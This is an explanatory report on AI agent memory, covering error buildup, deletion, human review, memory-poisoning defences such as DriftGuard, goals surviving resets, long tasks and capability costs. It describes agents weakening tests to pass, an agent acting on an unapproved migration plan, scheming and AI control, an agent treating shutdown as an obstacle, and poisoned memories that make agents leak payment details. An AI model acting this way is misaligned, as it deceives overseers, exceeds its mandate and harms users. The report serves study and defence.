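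An agent that repeatedly rewrites its notes can limit the buildup of errors by comparing the notes with a permanent log. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add up to Tε. Correcting the notes against the log every N rewrites limits the error to about Nε, however long the agent runs. With a correction every 50 rewrites, the bound after 1,000 rewrites is about 50ε instead of 1,000ε. This assumes that each correction removes nearly all of the error, which a language model might not manage.

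Suppose Dana notices the note and tells the agent to correct it. Goel and colleagues tested such requests in 100 scenarios. In each, they gave the agent a chain of related facts, then asked it to change one fact and forget another. A correction counted only if the agent had known the old answer and afterwards gave just the new one, including for facts that depended on the change. None of the five memory systems carried out more than 3.66% of the corrections. MilaMem carried out 47% of the deletions, Letta 19%, and the other three none.

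Part of this comes from how the researchers connected the systems to the test. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its identifier, but the connection didn't include that function. The test also sets a high standard, but Dana needs the system to meet it. If the agent has concluded from the false approval that a checkout fix takes ten minutes to release, that estimate has to change too.

With text files, Dana can skip the request and delete the note by hand. But by then the agent may have written a release guide that leaves out the tests, a weekly summary may describe the faster process, and a second agent may have copied the note. Deleting the original changes none of these. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion has to stay meaningful even after the content has become part of a skill (a stored procedure) or the model's parameters.

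Some systems don't erase the original either. MilaMem hides a deleted memory from search but keeps it in a raw log. Its deletion confirmation covers only the entries it hid, and other entries may contain the same information. A more careful design could record which earlier notes each note drew on. Deleting a note would then flag any later notes that drew on it for review, but not the changes the agent had already made to the shop's release script.

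Deletion is incomplete in commercial assistants as well. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) posed as invented people with unusual personal details in conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then deleted everything the controls allowed and asked the assistants about those details. Average leakage was 18% for ChatGPT, 15% for Replika, 10% for Copilot, 4% for Gemini and 2% for Claude. Some correct answers may have been lucky guesses, although the unusual details make this less likely. The study can't show where the information survived, because outsiders can't see inside these systems.

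### Whether people look at the store

Dana's note does no harm if Dana reads it in time. Figures on how often people open their assistant's memory page are hard to find, but interviews suggest that some never do. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories. Another expected detailed controls to be overwhelming, but still wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. A third wanted a single button in each chat rather than a setting several screens deep.

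Professionals may not be much more careful. Developers in *MemoSync* copied context documents into new projects with little revision. These samples are too small to show how common the habit is.

People who do look at an assistant's memory page may not see everything. Jarin and colleagues compared each assistant's page with what they could recover by asking about one personal detail at a time. On average, the pages showed 21 percentage points fewer of the details than asking recovered. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of the details, while asking recovered 71%. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none, while asking recovered 30% and 35%. Only Claude's page matched the answers, with both at 25%.

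Users who can open the memory file are better off reading it than asking the agent what it remembers, because the agent's answer is not reliable. Goel and colleagues scored five systems' accounts of their memories for completeness, accuracy and whether they gave the source of each memory. The scores were between 66 and 84%.

### What reading can reveal

One person's chat memories are usually few enough to read. In Dash and colleagues' data, people who had any memories had about 32 each on average, which would take a few minutes to read. A company's agents can produce far more. If fifty agents each do 20 tasks a day and write two notes per task, they produce 2,000 notes a day. At ten seconds a note, a reviewer would need about five and a half hours every day, and ten seconds isn't enough to look up the conversation behind a note.

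Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the time, evidence or authority to exercise real judgment. They suggest setting a minimum review time for decisions that affect safety. An organisation can also insert known errors into the material and count how many its reviewers catch. For memory, they recommend "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the default. Keeping memory minimal helps because reviewers read a smaller store more closely.

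Software could show reviewers the most important notes first, such as permissions and standing rules. That helps with a note like Dana's, which is plainly a permission. It would help less if the agent had written "Dana likes checkout fixes to go out quickly", which could lead to the same skipped tests. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note seemed from its text did not consistently predict unsafe actions.

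An auditor who reads an agent's entire memory may still get an incomplete picture, even if the notes are good enough for the agent's work. *MemAudit* (2026) tested how much hidden information about a user can be reconstructed from the memory an agent leaves behind. The agents completed nearly all their tasks, but only a moderate amount of the hidden information could be recovered from their full memory stores.

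Memory in vectors or weights is harder still, because the reader depends on the accuracy of whatever description the system gives of it.

Still, reading does catch some bad notes, at least when a language model does it. Goel and colleagues planted misleading or malicious memories in MilaMem and measured how often the agent's answers were unaffected. Answers were unaffected 40% of the time with no protection, 85% when a model screened each memory before storage, and 82% when a model screened memories only as the agent retrieved them. The screening looked for signs of an attack, which a mistaken note written in good faith might not have.

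### Testing the agent without the note

A developer who can't tell what a note will do can take it out and see what changes. For note j and action a, the effect is

P(a | s, m) − P(a | s, m without j),

which is the earlier measure of goal persistence applied to one note. To test Dana's note, the developer would give the agent a set of release tasks, run it on each with and without the note, and count how often it skips the full tests.

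Large effects show up quickly. If the agent skips the tests in 25% of runs with the note and 5% without it, and the developer does n = 50 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.05 × 0.95/50) ≈ 0.07.

The 20-point difference is almost three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Telling 3% from 1% with the same confidence takes about 800 runs of each kind. Testing every note in a store of 200 notes 50 times would take 10,000 runs for just one set of tasks.

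Removing one note at a time can also fail to reveal an aim that several notes support. If two notes each lead the agent to skip the tests, removing only one may not change its behavior, and each note will then look harmless. A developer can reduce this problem by removing related notes together, such as all the notes from one session.

### DriftGuard

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, found a way to do most of this testing in advance. To show why it is needed, they describe an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious by the usual measures but is harmless, while another looks routine but causes the agent to send the customer's payment details to an attacker. Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the harm.

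DriftGuard works in five steps:

1. The researchers stop the agent just before an action and save its exact state.
2. A language model rewrites one of the retrieved memories, taking out any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful facts.
3. The agent continues from the saved state, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one. The researchers repeat the pair three times and take the majority result.
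4. They record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation or rescued a failed task. A smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, learns to predict these four results from what is known before the action.
5. In real use, the smaller model scores each retrieved memory. If its highest prediction passes a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it.

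The compute-heavy replays therefore happen only during training. Pan and colleagues tested detection on three benchmarks of planted memories. For an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the table shows the share of harmful memories each method caught when it also flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they tried, had a few worked examples in its prompt.

| Benchmark | Harmful share of memories | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5 |
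|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4% | 55% | 40% |

These rates would still create a lot of work for a human reviewer. About 41 of every 1,000 memories in MPBench are harmful. DriftGuard would catch 23 of them but also flag 96 harmless ones, so about four in five flags would be false alarms.

False alarms do less harm when the system rewrites a flagged memory instead of deleting it. Pan and colleagues also tested DriftGuard as a live defence against three kinds of attack on each of three further benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 20 to 77% of cases without protection, in 9 to 20% when a language model read the retrieved memories and judged them, and in 3 to 6% with DriftGuard. The agents also completed more of their real tasks with DriftGuard. It added 1.5 seconds per task, compared with 8.5 seconds for the model that read the memories.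 But DriftGuard depends on a well-chosen threshold. When Pan and colleagues set it close to zero, the system rewrote nearly every memory and task success collapsed.

Reading alone removed most of the danger in these tests, and training on the effects of memories removed much of the rest. But the memories were attacks, and Pan and colleagues knew in advance what a successful attack looked like. They also changed only one memory at a time, so the training misses effects that depend on several memories together.

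An enduring goal gives a system like this less to learn from, because an agent that hurries every release may go months without breaking a policy or failing a task. To train a detector for such goals, developers would first have to decide which changes in behaviour they object to and build test situations in which the goal makes a difference, such as a release with a bug that only the full tests would catch.

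## Goals that memory limits do not reach

Scoping, resets, factual stores and legible notes all act on an agent's memory store. But an aim can also reach a new session through the model's weights, if training put it there, or through the files and messages the agent works with, if an earlier session left it there. And if a single task lasts for months, an aim can guide the agent for that whole time even when memory is scoped to the task.

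### Aims in the weights

Suppose a coding agent sometimes skips tests to finish sooner. It may have picked up the habit in one unusual session, when an impatient user led it to write a note. Or the habit may come from training, in which case the agent arrives at it afresh in every session. With invented figures, the share of sessions in which the agent skips tests might look like this:

| Source of the habit | Before any notes | With notes loaded | After a wipe |
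|---|---|---|---|
| One unusual session | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Training | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Wiping memory removes the habit the agent picked up from the impatient user, but not the one it learned in training. Goal persistence is 38 points in the top row and zero in the bottom row, so that measure alone would miss the trained habit.

Real agents differ in how much their behavior depends on memory. In Liang and colleagues' cases of broken safeguards, Sonnet 5 rarely weakened the test without its notes, so deleting them would remove nearly all of the problem. GPT-5.6 weakened the test in more than a third of cases even without notes. Memory did not cause those cases, though some may have been honest mistakes.

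Wiping memory can still limit the damage from a trained disposition that appears only in some situations. Redwood Research's 2025 post on memetic spread suggests that a model is unlikely to come out of training scheming (secretly working against its developers) in every context. Memory could make occasional scheming consistent, and a wipe would reverse that. If a model schemed in one of every 200 sessions that started with empty memory, a company running 10,000 such sessions a day would still have about 50 with scheming, but none of them could build on the others through notes.

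The same post compares memory limits with AI control, the practice of designing safeguards on the assumption that the deployed model is trying to defeat them. Safeguards that work under that assumption should also work against aims that spread through memory. But safeguards against the spread of aims through memory do not necessarily work against a model that schemes from the start, because it needs no notes to do so.

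Some developers may also store an agent's memories in its weights by retraining it every few days on recent code, conversations and events, so that it recalls them without notes. An aim in that material might then enter the weights, and deleting the note files would no longer remove it. Redwood Research adds that some kinds of retraining make it harder for an aim to enter the weights this way. If people rate the agent's work and the developer trains on their ratings, people decide what to reinforce, and the agent has no obvious way to pass a particular message to later versions.

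### Plans left in shared files

Redwood Research counts shared code bases and workspaces on Slack, a workplace chat service, as implicit long-term memory. Goals can accumulate in them through ordinary work.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its search page. The agent decides that the site needs a new search engine and adds a six-step migration plan to the shared repository. It completes two steps, opens tickets for the other four, and leaves comments in the code marking where the old engine should be removed. That night, the company wipes the agent's memory store. The next morning, it asks the agent, in a fresh session, to correct a spelling mistake in the search results. While looking for the right file, the agent finds the plan and carries out the third step.

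Nobody approved the migration, but the new session has no way to detect that, and the team has agreed on most plans in a shared repository.

In the notation used earlier, the plan comes back as part of the situation s and not through the memory m. A comparison of sessions with and without memory would miss it, because the plan is there in both. To find it, the developer has to change the surroundings instead and measure

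P(a | s, m) − P(a | s′, m),

where s′ is a copy of the repository without the plan. If the agent works on the migration in 30% of runs with the plan and 1% without it, the plan is the cause. The developer would have to suspect the plan before running this test.

The unwanted stocks that Menon and colleagues' simulated fund managers inherited are another example, since a memory wipe would not have sold them.

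People can also carry an agent's aim from one session to the next. A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether an AI could use humans as a memory bank between prompts. For example, an engineer who has read the agent's plan might ask the next session to "carry on with the search migration". That session would then receive the agent's own idea as a legitimate request from a person.

A company cannot wipe its repository without losing the finished work. It could require agents to keep their plans in a separate folder until a person approves them, and use the version history to find everything an agent wrote in one session. These measures would catch the plan and the tickets but do less about the half-converted code, which gives the next agent a reason to finish the conversion even if every written plan is gone.

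Engineers are more likely to notice an odd plan in shared files than in an agent's private notes, because they read code and tickets as part of their jobs.

### Tasks that last for months

A scoped store closes only when its task ends, and memory wiped between tasks also lasts until then. If the task takes months, the agent is allowed to keep its plans and notes throughout. An unwanted aim among them would not count as an enduring goal, because the task where it arose has not ended.

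METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon t months after November 2026 will be

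H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours.

It would pass 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in August 2027, and 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in the autumn of 2028.

These dates depend more on the trend continuing than on the exact starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the dates by only about four months.

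Agents have already done some longer jobs, with imperfect results, when the specification was very clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) mentions building a web browser, building a C compiler and porting a very large game to another platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a month of human work would take 32 hours, so a memory store for that task might close after a day and a half. But the agent would still make a month's worth of decisions with the same notes, and it couldn't do much to speed up projects that have to wait for customers or laboratory results.

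The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to form an unwanted aim and save it. Suppose, for illustration, that this has a 0.1% chance of happening during each stretch of work that would take a human an hour. The chance of it happening at least once is then 2.7% in a 27-hour task, 15% in a 160-hour task and 86% in a 2,000-hour task. Wiping memory after every task would keep the aim out of the next task but not out of the rest of the current one.

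METR chooses tasks that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, so it is not easy to apply the natural remedy of breaking the task up. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

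### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, has argued that an agent able to finish long tasks will behave as if it wants things:

1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish anyway, the agent has to get round each obstacle and return to the same target. If it went after a new target each time, it would rarely finish anything.
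3. An agent that keeps returning to one target, whatever gets in the way, behaves as if it wants that target. Soares means only the behaviour, and makes no claim about what goes on inside.
4. The target need not be the one that developers trained for or asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control.
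5. If people try to shut such an agent down, they become one more obstacle.

Soares doubts that anyone could avoid this by asking for a complete plan in advance. Even in chess, the opponent has too many possible replies for a program to list a move for each beforehand, so it has to choose again after each reply. In a biology project, a surprising result may force the researcher to rethink the whole question.

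If Soares is right, an agent cannot carry out a month-long project without lasting aims, because notes good enough to get the project past every obstacle would also keep the agent pursuing its target.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, objected that Soares's argument blurs two kinds of wanting. An agent told to achieve X will already look for ways around obstacles to X, but it may do the same for Y if told to achieve Y, so people can control this kind of want by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on it having wants that people cannot control or test for, and skill at long tasks doesn't show that it has them.

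Christiano also thought that Soares was not giving the evidence enough weight. Models were getting steadily better at longer tasks, and if that ability comes with worrying wants, each better model that lacks them should lower one's confidence in the link. Christiano asked for an example of a task that models could not do without such wants, and suspected that no result would change Soares's mind. Soares considers models of that period too limited for their lack of wants to be much evidence.

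Christiano does expect more capable models to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward across many kinds of situations may come to want reward, or something that regularly accompanies it. This depends more on general competence than on task length. The goal would also be in the model's weights, so shorter tasks and smaller memory stores would not prevent it.

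Another participant in the debate described how an agent might complete a six-month project without wanting the outcome. During training, a person reviews the agent's work an hour at a time and rates how well it seems to serve the long-term objective. The agent might then learn to do whatever the reviewer will approve of in the next hour. It is unclear how much worse this agent would perform than one trained on final results, though training on six-month results would be very expensive anyway.

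The same participant thought language-model agents of the time were fairly safe in this respect because their persistence came from prompts and surrounding software that people had designed. The participant said this would change if most of the agents' ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so this reassurance is now weaker.

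### Drexler's bounded services

Large projects may not need a single lasting agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and stops. A translation system, the standard example, might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it applies that knowledge only to turning one text into another. Drexler argues that a system built for tasks with a fixed time limit doesn't need open-ended goals such as preserving itself or acquiring resources, however intelligent it is, even when its tasks contribute to a long-term project.

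Drexler also separates learning from acting. A developer of self-driving cars can pool the whole fleet's experience, perhaps millions of miles a day, and use it to build and test the next software version. Knowledge accumulates this way without any individual car having to remember anything.

In a later essay, Drexler applies the idea to large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. An "open agency" divides the work into roles:

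- **Proposing.** Models generate a range of plans for a goal that people supply, and most of these plans end up discarded.
- **Choosing.** Other models compare and criticise the plans to help people select one.
- **Acting.** Separate agents carry out small steps, each with a budget and a deadline.
- **Monitoring.** Independent systems check the results, and people revise the plan.

Under Drexler's design, several models could suggest ways to speed up the search page, and an engineer might decide that migrating to a new search engine was not worth the trouble. If the engineer chose the migration, one agent might get a day to convert the product pages, with a memory store that closes that evening. The plan would still last for months, but as a document that people had approved and could change. The design therefore depends on controlling who can edit the shared files, since an agent that could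 quietly add a step to the plan could get around its own deadline.

Drexler accepts that a single agent may work better for narrow tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving. For large projects, he expects that merging planning, action and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and simplify nothing.

The roles do not have to go to different models, and Drexler says very capable models could fill any or all of them. But if a company used the same model throughout, a bad disposition in the model's weights would be present in the planner, the critics and the monitors. This risk is a good reason for the design to include diverse and independent checks. A collection of services could also behave like an agent as a whole, and the 2019 report lists the conditions for avoiding this as a subject for further study. Soares could reply that a project which returns to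 its target after every setback shows the behaviour in question, whether one agent or fifty carry it out. Even so, people could change the target by editing the plan, which is the kind of control Christiano has in mind.

### Evidence that would favour each view

When Menon and colleagues replaced an agent's goal after 15 steps, some models switched at once and others kept pursuing the old goal. Researchers could test Christiano's distinction by repeating this after a day's worth of work, then a month's. If agents that were better at long tasks became harder to redirect, that would support Soares. If they switched as readily after a month as after an hour, that would support Christiano's objection. In either case, the agent could still be hiding an aim it acquired in training.

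A useful test of Drexler's view would compare one agent that keeps continuous notes with a series of fresh agents, each given a bounded step, the current files and a short handover. The tasks should resemble METR's debugging example, because nobody disputes that a thousand separate maths problems can go to a thousand agents. If the series finished nearly as many projects as the single agent, that would support Drexler's view. If the series kept repeating failed fixes and the single agent did not, some long tasks probably do need one agent to pursue them continuously.

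How companies organise their work is also evidence about Drexler's claim that merging roles brings little benefit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. This is close to Drexler's division of roles, but people may hold those roles only because models are still bad at them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Drexler's claim will be much more convincing if companies still keep the roles apart once models can fill all of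 them well.

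## What the limits cost in capability

A developer who limits an agent's memory gives up some of the capability that memory provides. The size of the loss depends on how much the agent's old notes were helping and on whether the limit removes the notes that helped.

### How much agents gain from remembering

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured what memory adds by running each agent twice through the same sequence of related problems, once keeping its experience from earlier problems and once starting every problem afresh. One of the six sequences has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables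 and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

The main measure is the normalised gain,

g = (r_memory − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh),

which compares the average score with memory, the average score without it and the highest possible score. An agent that scores 0.40 afresh and 0.55 with memory, out of a possible 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. This gain is also what a developer would lose by wiping the store after every problem, so it is a measured counterpart of the relearning cost L in the earlier model of resets.

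| Memory | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad the agent edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
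| Notepad the agent edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude, mostly correctly, that keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, however, the memory system Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, and its overall score was lower by less than the margin of error.

Even the best system gained only a quarter of what memory could have added. It learned most clearly when forecasting sales and monitoring radio channels. In poker, epidemiological studies and work on a code base, it did about as well when it started afresh. Wiping memory after every problem would therefore reduce performance a lot in some jobs and very little in others. These models are no longer the best available, and a model that made better use of its memory would lose more from a wipe.

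The benefit was more consistent in *SCLATE* (2026), which put ten models through 30 simulated workdays. For all ten, every memory setup beat the same agent without memory. But adding a separate memory system to the agent's built-in notes lowered its score in 11 of 50 comparisons. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that stored experience rarely compounds in practice. It argues that the value of a recalled experience depends on the state of the agent that receives it.

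### What strict scoping would lose

In *Continual Learning Bench*, the gains come from related problems, such as questions about the same database. A memory store scoped to a single project would preserve those gains. Strict scoping loses only what an agent could have learned from other kinds of tasks.

Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, measured this quantity, which they call forward transfer:

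FWT(A→B) = Acc_B(A, then B) − Acc_B(B only),

where Acc_B is the success rate on task B. If it is positive, a developer who confines memory to task B loses that much. If it is negative, the developer gains by scoping.

The experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms. Each had two kinds of task. An agent running on the model Qwen-Plus practised on 200 tasks of one kind and then faced 100 test tasks. In some runs, it had first practised on 200 tasks of the other kind. It stored either raw transcripts or short "insights" that the model drew from them, such as advice to check countertops and tables first when looking for a bowl. The table gives success rates in per cent.

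| Test task | No memory | Transcripts, same task only | Transcripts, both tasks | Insights, same task only | Insights, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: put a clean object somewhere | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| ALFWorld: put an object somewhere | 95 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| BabyAI: find an object | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |
| BabyAI: go to, pick up or open something | 70 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 73.0 |

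On the cleaning task, the agent did best with a strictly scoped store of transcripts. When it also had transcripts of the simpler task, it tended to copy the sequence in them, which was to take an object, carry it and put it down, with no cleaning in between. Carrying over these old transcripts cut success by 26 points on the hard test tasks, those the agent had failed without memory, while success on the others rose slightly.

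Scoping would have hurt performance the most in the last row. There the agent reached 73% with insights from both tasks and 65.5% with insights from one, a lower score than with no memory. With 100 test tasks and two runs per condition, gaps of a few points may be chance, but the results show that strict scoping can help or hurt by similar amounts.

Sharing a store can also make an agent worse at tasks it has already learned. In one BabyAI variant, where the software indexed each insight separately, experience of the mixed task improved performance on the search task by 15 points, but performance on the mixed task afterwards fell by 10. The store had filled up with nearly identical notes about searching a grid, which crowded out older notes at retrieval, a problem that separate stores would have prevented.

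Leaving details out of memory can improve capability but reduce safety. Insights carried over to new tasks better than transcripts did because they leave out the details of the original task. But the notes that did the most harm in Liang and colleagues' experiments had lost the conditions under which a permission applied. A developer might keep most of the capability and safety benefits by sharing advice, such as where bowls usually are, while keeping permissions inside their scope, though nobody seems to have tested this. Insights may not always work better, since Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's Anti-Persistence agent did better with records of past episodes than with stored rules.

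How much one task can help with another also depends on the tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks. In some sequences, later tasks were designed to reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, while ordinary sequences didn't guarantee any reuse. In the ordinary sequences, and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. The sequences designed for reuse showed the differences between better and worse memory designs much more clearly.

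A developer should draw the boundary of each memory store around tasks that share parts. Suppose an online shop's agent works out how sales tax applies to invoices, and later has to calculate refunds. If each job has its own store, the agent must work out the tax rules twice. If the whole accounts department shares one store, the agent can reuse the rules, but an unwanted aim from the invoicing work can also carry over to the refunds.

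### What resets and size limits would lose

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested how much capability an agent loses when its memory store has a maximum size. An agent running on GPT-5-mini practised on 100 ALFWorld tasks and then attempted 50 new ones. It solved 39 without memory and 47 to 49 with memory, which also cut the number of steps it needed by about half.

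Keeping only the latest 50 memories did not measurably reduce the agent's performance. It solved 48 of the new tasks with them and 47 with all 100 practice memories. In a longer run of 200 tasks, it solved 182 without memory, 192 with all its memories and 190 with the latest 50, so the limited memory kept most of the benefit. This is encouraging for designs that let old entries expire. A full wipe reduces performance more, because the agent starts its next task with no memories.

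Reddy also tried choosing which memories to keep. The system, TraceRetain, gives each memory i a score

s_i = w · φ_i,

where φ_i lists features such as whether the attempt succeeded, how old the memory is, how often the agent has used it and whether it duplicates another, and w holds the weight of each feature. When the store is full, the lowest-scoring memory goes. On ordinary tasks this did no better than simpler rules.

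The choice of rule mattered more when Reddy added three failed attempts to the store for every real entry. The share of retrieved memories that were relevant fell from 20% to 12% with an unlimited store and from 16% to 4% when the system kept only the latest 50 entries. It stayed at about 17% with the better of TraceRetain's two scoring rules. But the agent solved 94 to 97 of 100 tasks under all of these rules, a difference too small to distinguish them. The artificial noise also favored TraceRetain, because it gives failed and duplicate entries lower scores.

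These results probably understate how much forgetting would hurt performance in real work. ALFWorld repeats a few kinds of chore, so the latest 50 tasks cover most of what the agent needs, but a company's agent may need much older facts. A size limit chosen for performance also can't replace a safety reset. TraceRetain favours memories that the agent uses often, so it could keep an overbroad permission indefinitely, as could a rule that deletes unused memories.

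### When a limit improves performance

Old material can make an agent perform worse even when none of it is false. *Context modification as a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a test by the database company Chroma in which all 18 models performed worse as their context grew, often by a double-digit percentage. Developers call this "context rot" and already respond by cutting irrelevant material and giving parts of a job to agents with separate contexts. In *How to Fix Your Context*, Willison describes both techniques as ways to improve performance.

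Memory outside the context window degrades in a similar way. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), stale and low-quality entries come to dominate what the system retrieves, so it needs a way to forget. *From Storage to Experience* adds that errors spread through a store that grows without limit.

Full histories worked well in *Continual Learning Bench*, but they covered only tens of problems, all from one domain, so much of the old material was still relevant. A limit is more likely to help an agent whose memory mixes material from many jobs.

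The LessWrong post proposes using this to achieve a negative "alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up for safety, and a negative one means that a safety measure also improves performance, so developers would adopt it for that benefit. In one version of the proposal, the software warns the model that an old message will disappear after a set number of turns, and the model has to restate whatever still matters. This keeps the context short and makes it harder for the model to retain reasoning it never wrote down. The post proposes an experiment but reports no results. The method could weaken enduring goals or help preserve them, because an agent asked to restate what matters can restate an unwanted aim, though the aim would then at least be in writing.

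Separating kinds of memory may also improve performance. Roynard tested the separate knowledge layer on questions about long conversations, using 80 questions from 20 conversations in each condition. When questions went to a store suited to their type, scores were 0.106 higher for resolving contradictions and 0.150 higher for questions about time than with one undivided store. Overall accuracy rose from 33.4% to 46.3%, a gain of 12.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 22).

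This is weak evidence, as Roynard acknowledges. The pilot covered only the two kinds of question on which existing systems do worst, and the same fairly small model wrote and graded the answers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of dividing the stores from the effect of sending each question to the right one, because the software was told the correct type of every question. When Roynard replaced those correct types with a simple keyword rule, in a trial on two conversations, the divided stores scored 0.125 lower than the single one.

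*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* reaches a similar conclusion from a broader set of tasks, including coding, web browsing and long conversations. It reports that designs with a single memory have limitations when different kinds of work alternate, and proposes separate system and personal stores, with a small component that decides which to read or update.

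The best amount of memory also varies from one request to the next. SteeM, a research system, lets users set how strongly an agent relies on its memory. Someone who wants a fresh idea for a campaign could turn the setting down, and someone who wants a monthly report to match earlier ones could turn it up. Such a control would reliably protect against old aims only if turning it down made the software withhold stored notes from the agent.

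### Why no exchange rate exists yet

Nobody can say how much capability an agent loses for a given reduction in goal persistence, because the studies of capability and the studies of goal persistence use different tasks and different systems. Hu, Long and Wang measured success at household chores with Qwen-Plus, while Liang and colleagues measured unsafe actions in high-stakes scenarios, mostly with Claude models.

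The closest available evidence comes from studies of leakage in chat. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues tested similarity thresholds and recorded both the harm a limit prevented and the useful memories it blocked. But their experiments concerned irrelevant facts and beliefs about a user, not aims left over from earlier tasks.

A proper comparison would run the same agent through the same sequence of work with an unrestricted store, a separate store for each project, a store wiped weekly and a store that holds only facts. For each, researchers would measure the gain g on ordinary tasks and how much the memory changes unwanted behaviour in test situations mixed in among those tasks. Some limits might do worse than others on both measures, and developers could discard those without deciding how much capability to give up for safety.

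### Whether readable text can hold enough

Memory is easiest to scope, reset and inspect when it is text, so the largest loss of capability might come from requiring text. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on LessWrong, argues that text may be enough for most work and that early adoption could entrench it. The series counts the instruction and skill files of today's coding agents as early forms of continual learning, and argues that major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning.

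*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that when a developer tries to train a day's experience into a model's weights, the model usually loses older skills, or else the data supports only a very small change. It predicts that context and stored notes, which avoid both problems, will replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that notes cannot do this for open-ended learning. In the discussion of *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues from a thought experiment:

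1. Train a model on data from which someone has removed all linear algebra, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window.
2. The ideas build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them.
3. A model processes its context through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token. It has to get from unfamiliar words to a useful next word within those layers.
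4. The model can write notes, but the notes are only more text. At the next token it has to make sense of them with the same weights and the same number of layers.
5. A human student with the same books would succeed after some weeks, because the student's brain changes along the way. The student's notes are useful only because of that change.

Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the textbooks, no matter how many notes it wrote. If that is right, some kinds of understanding have to be in the weights.

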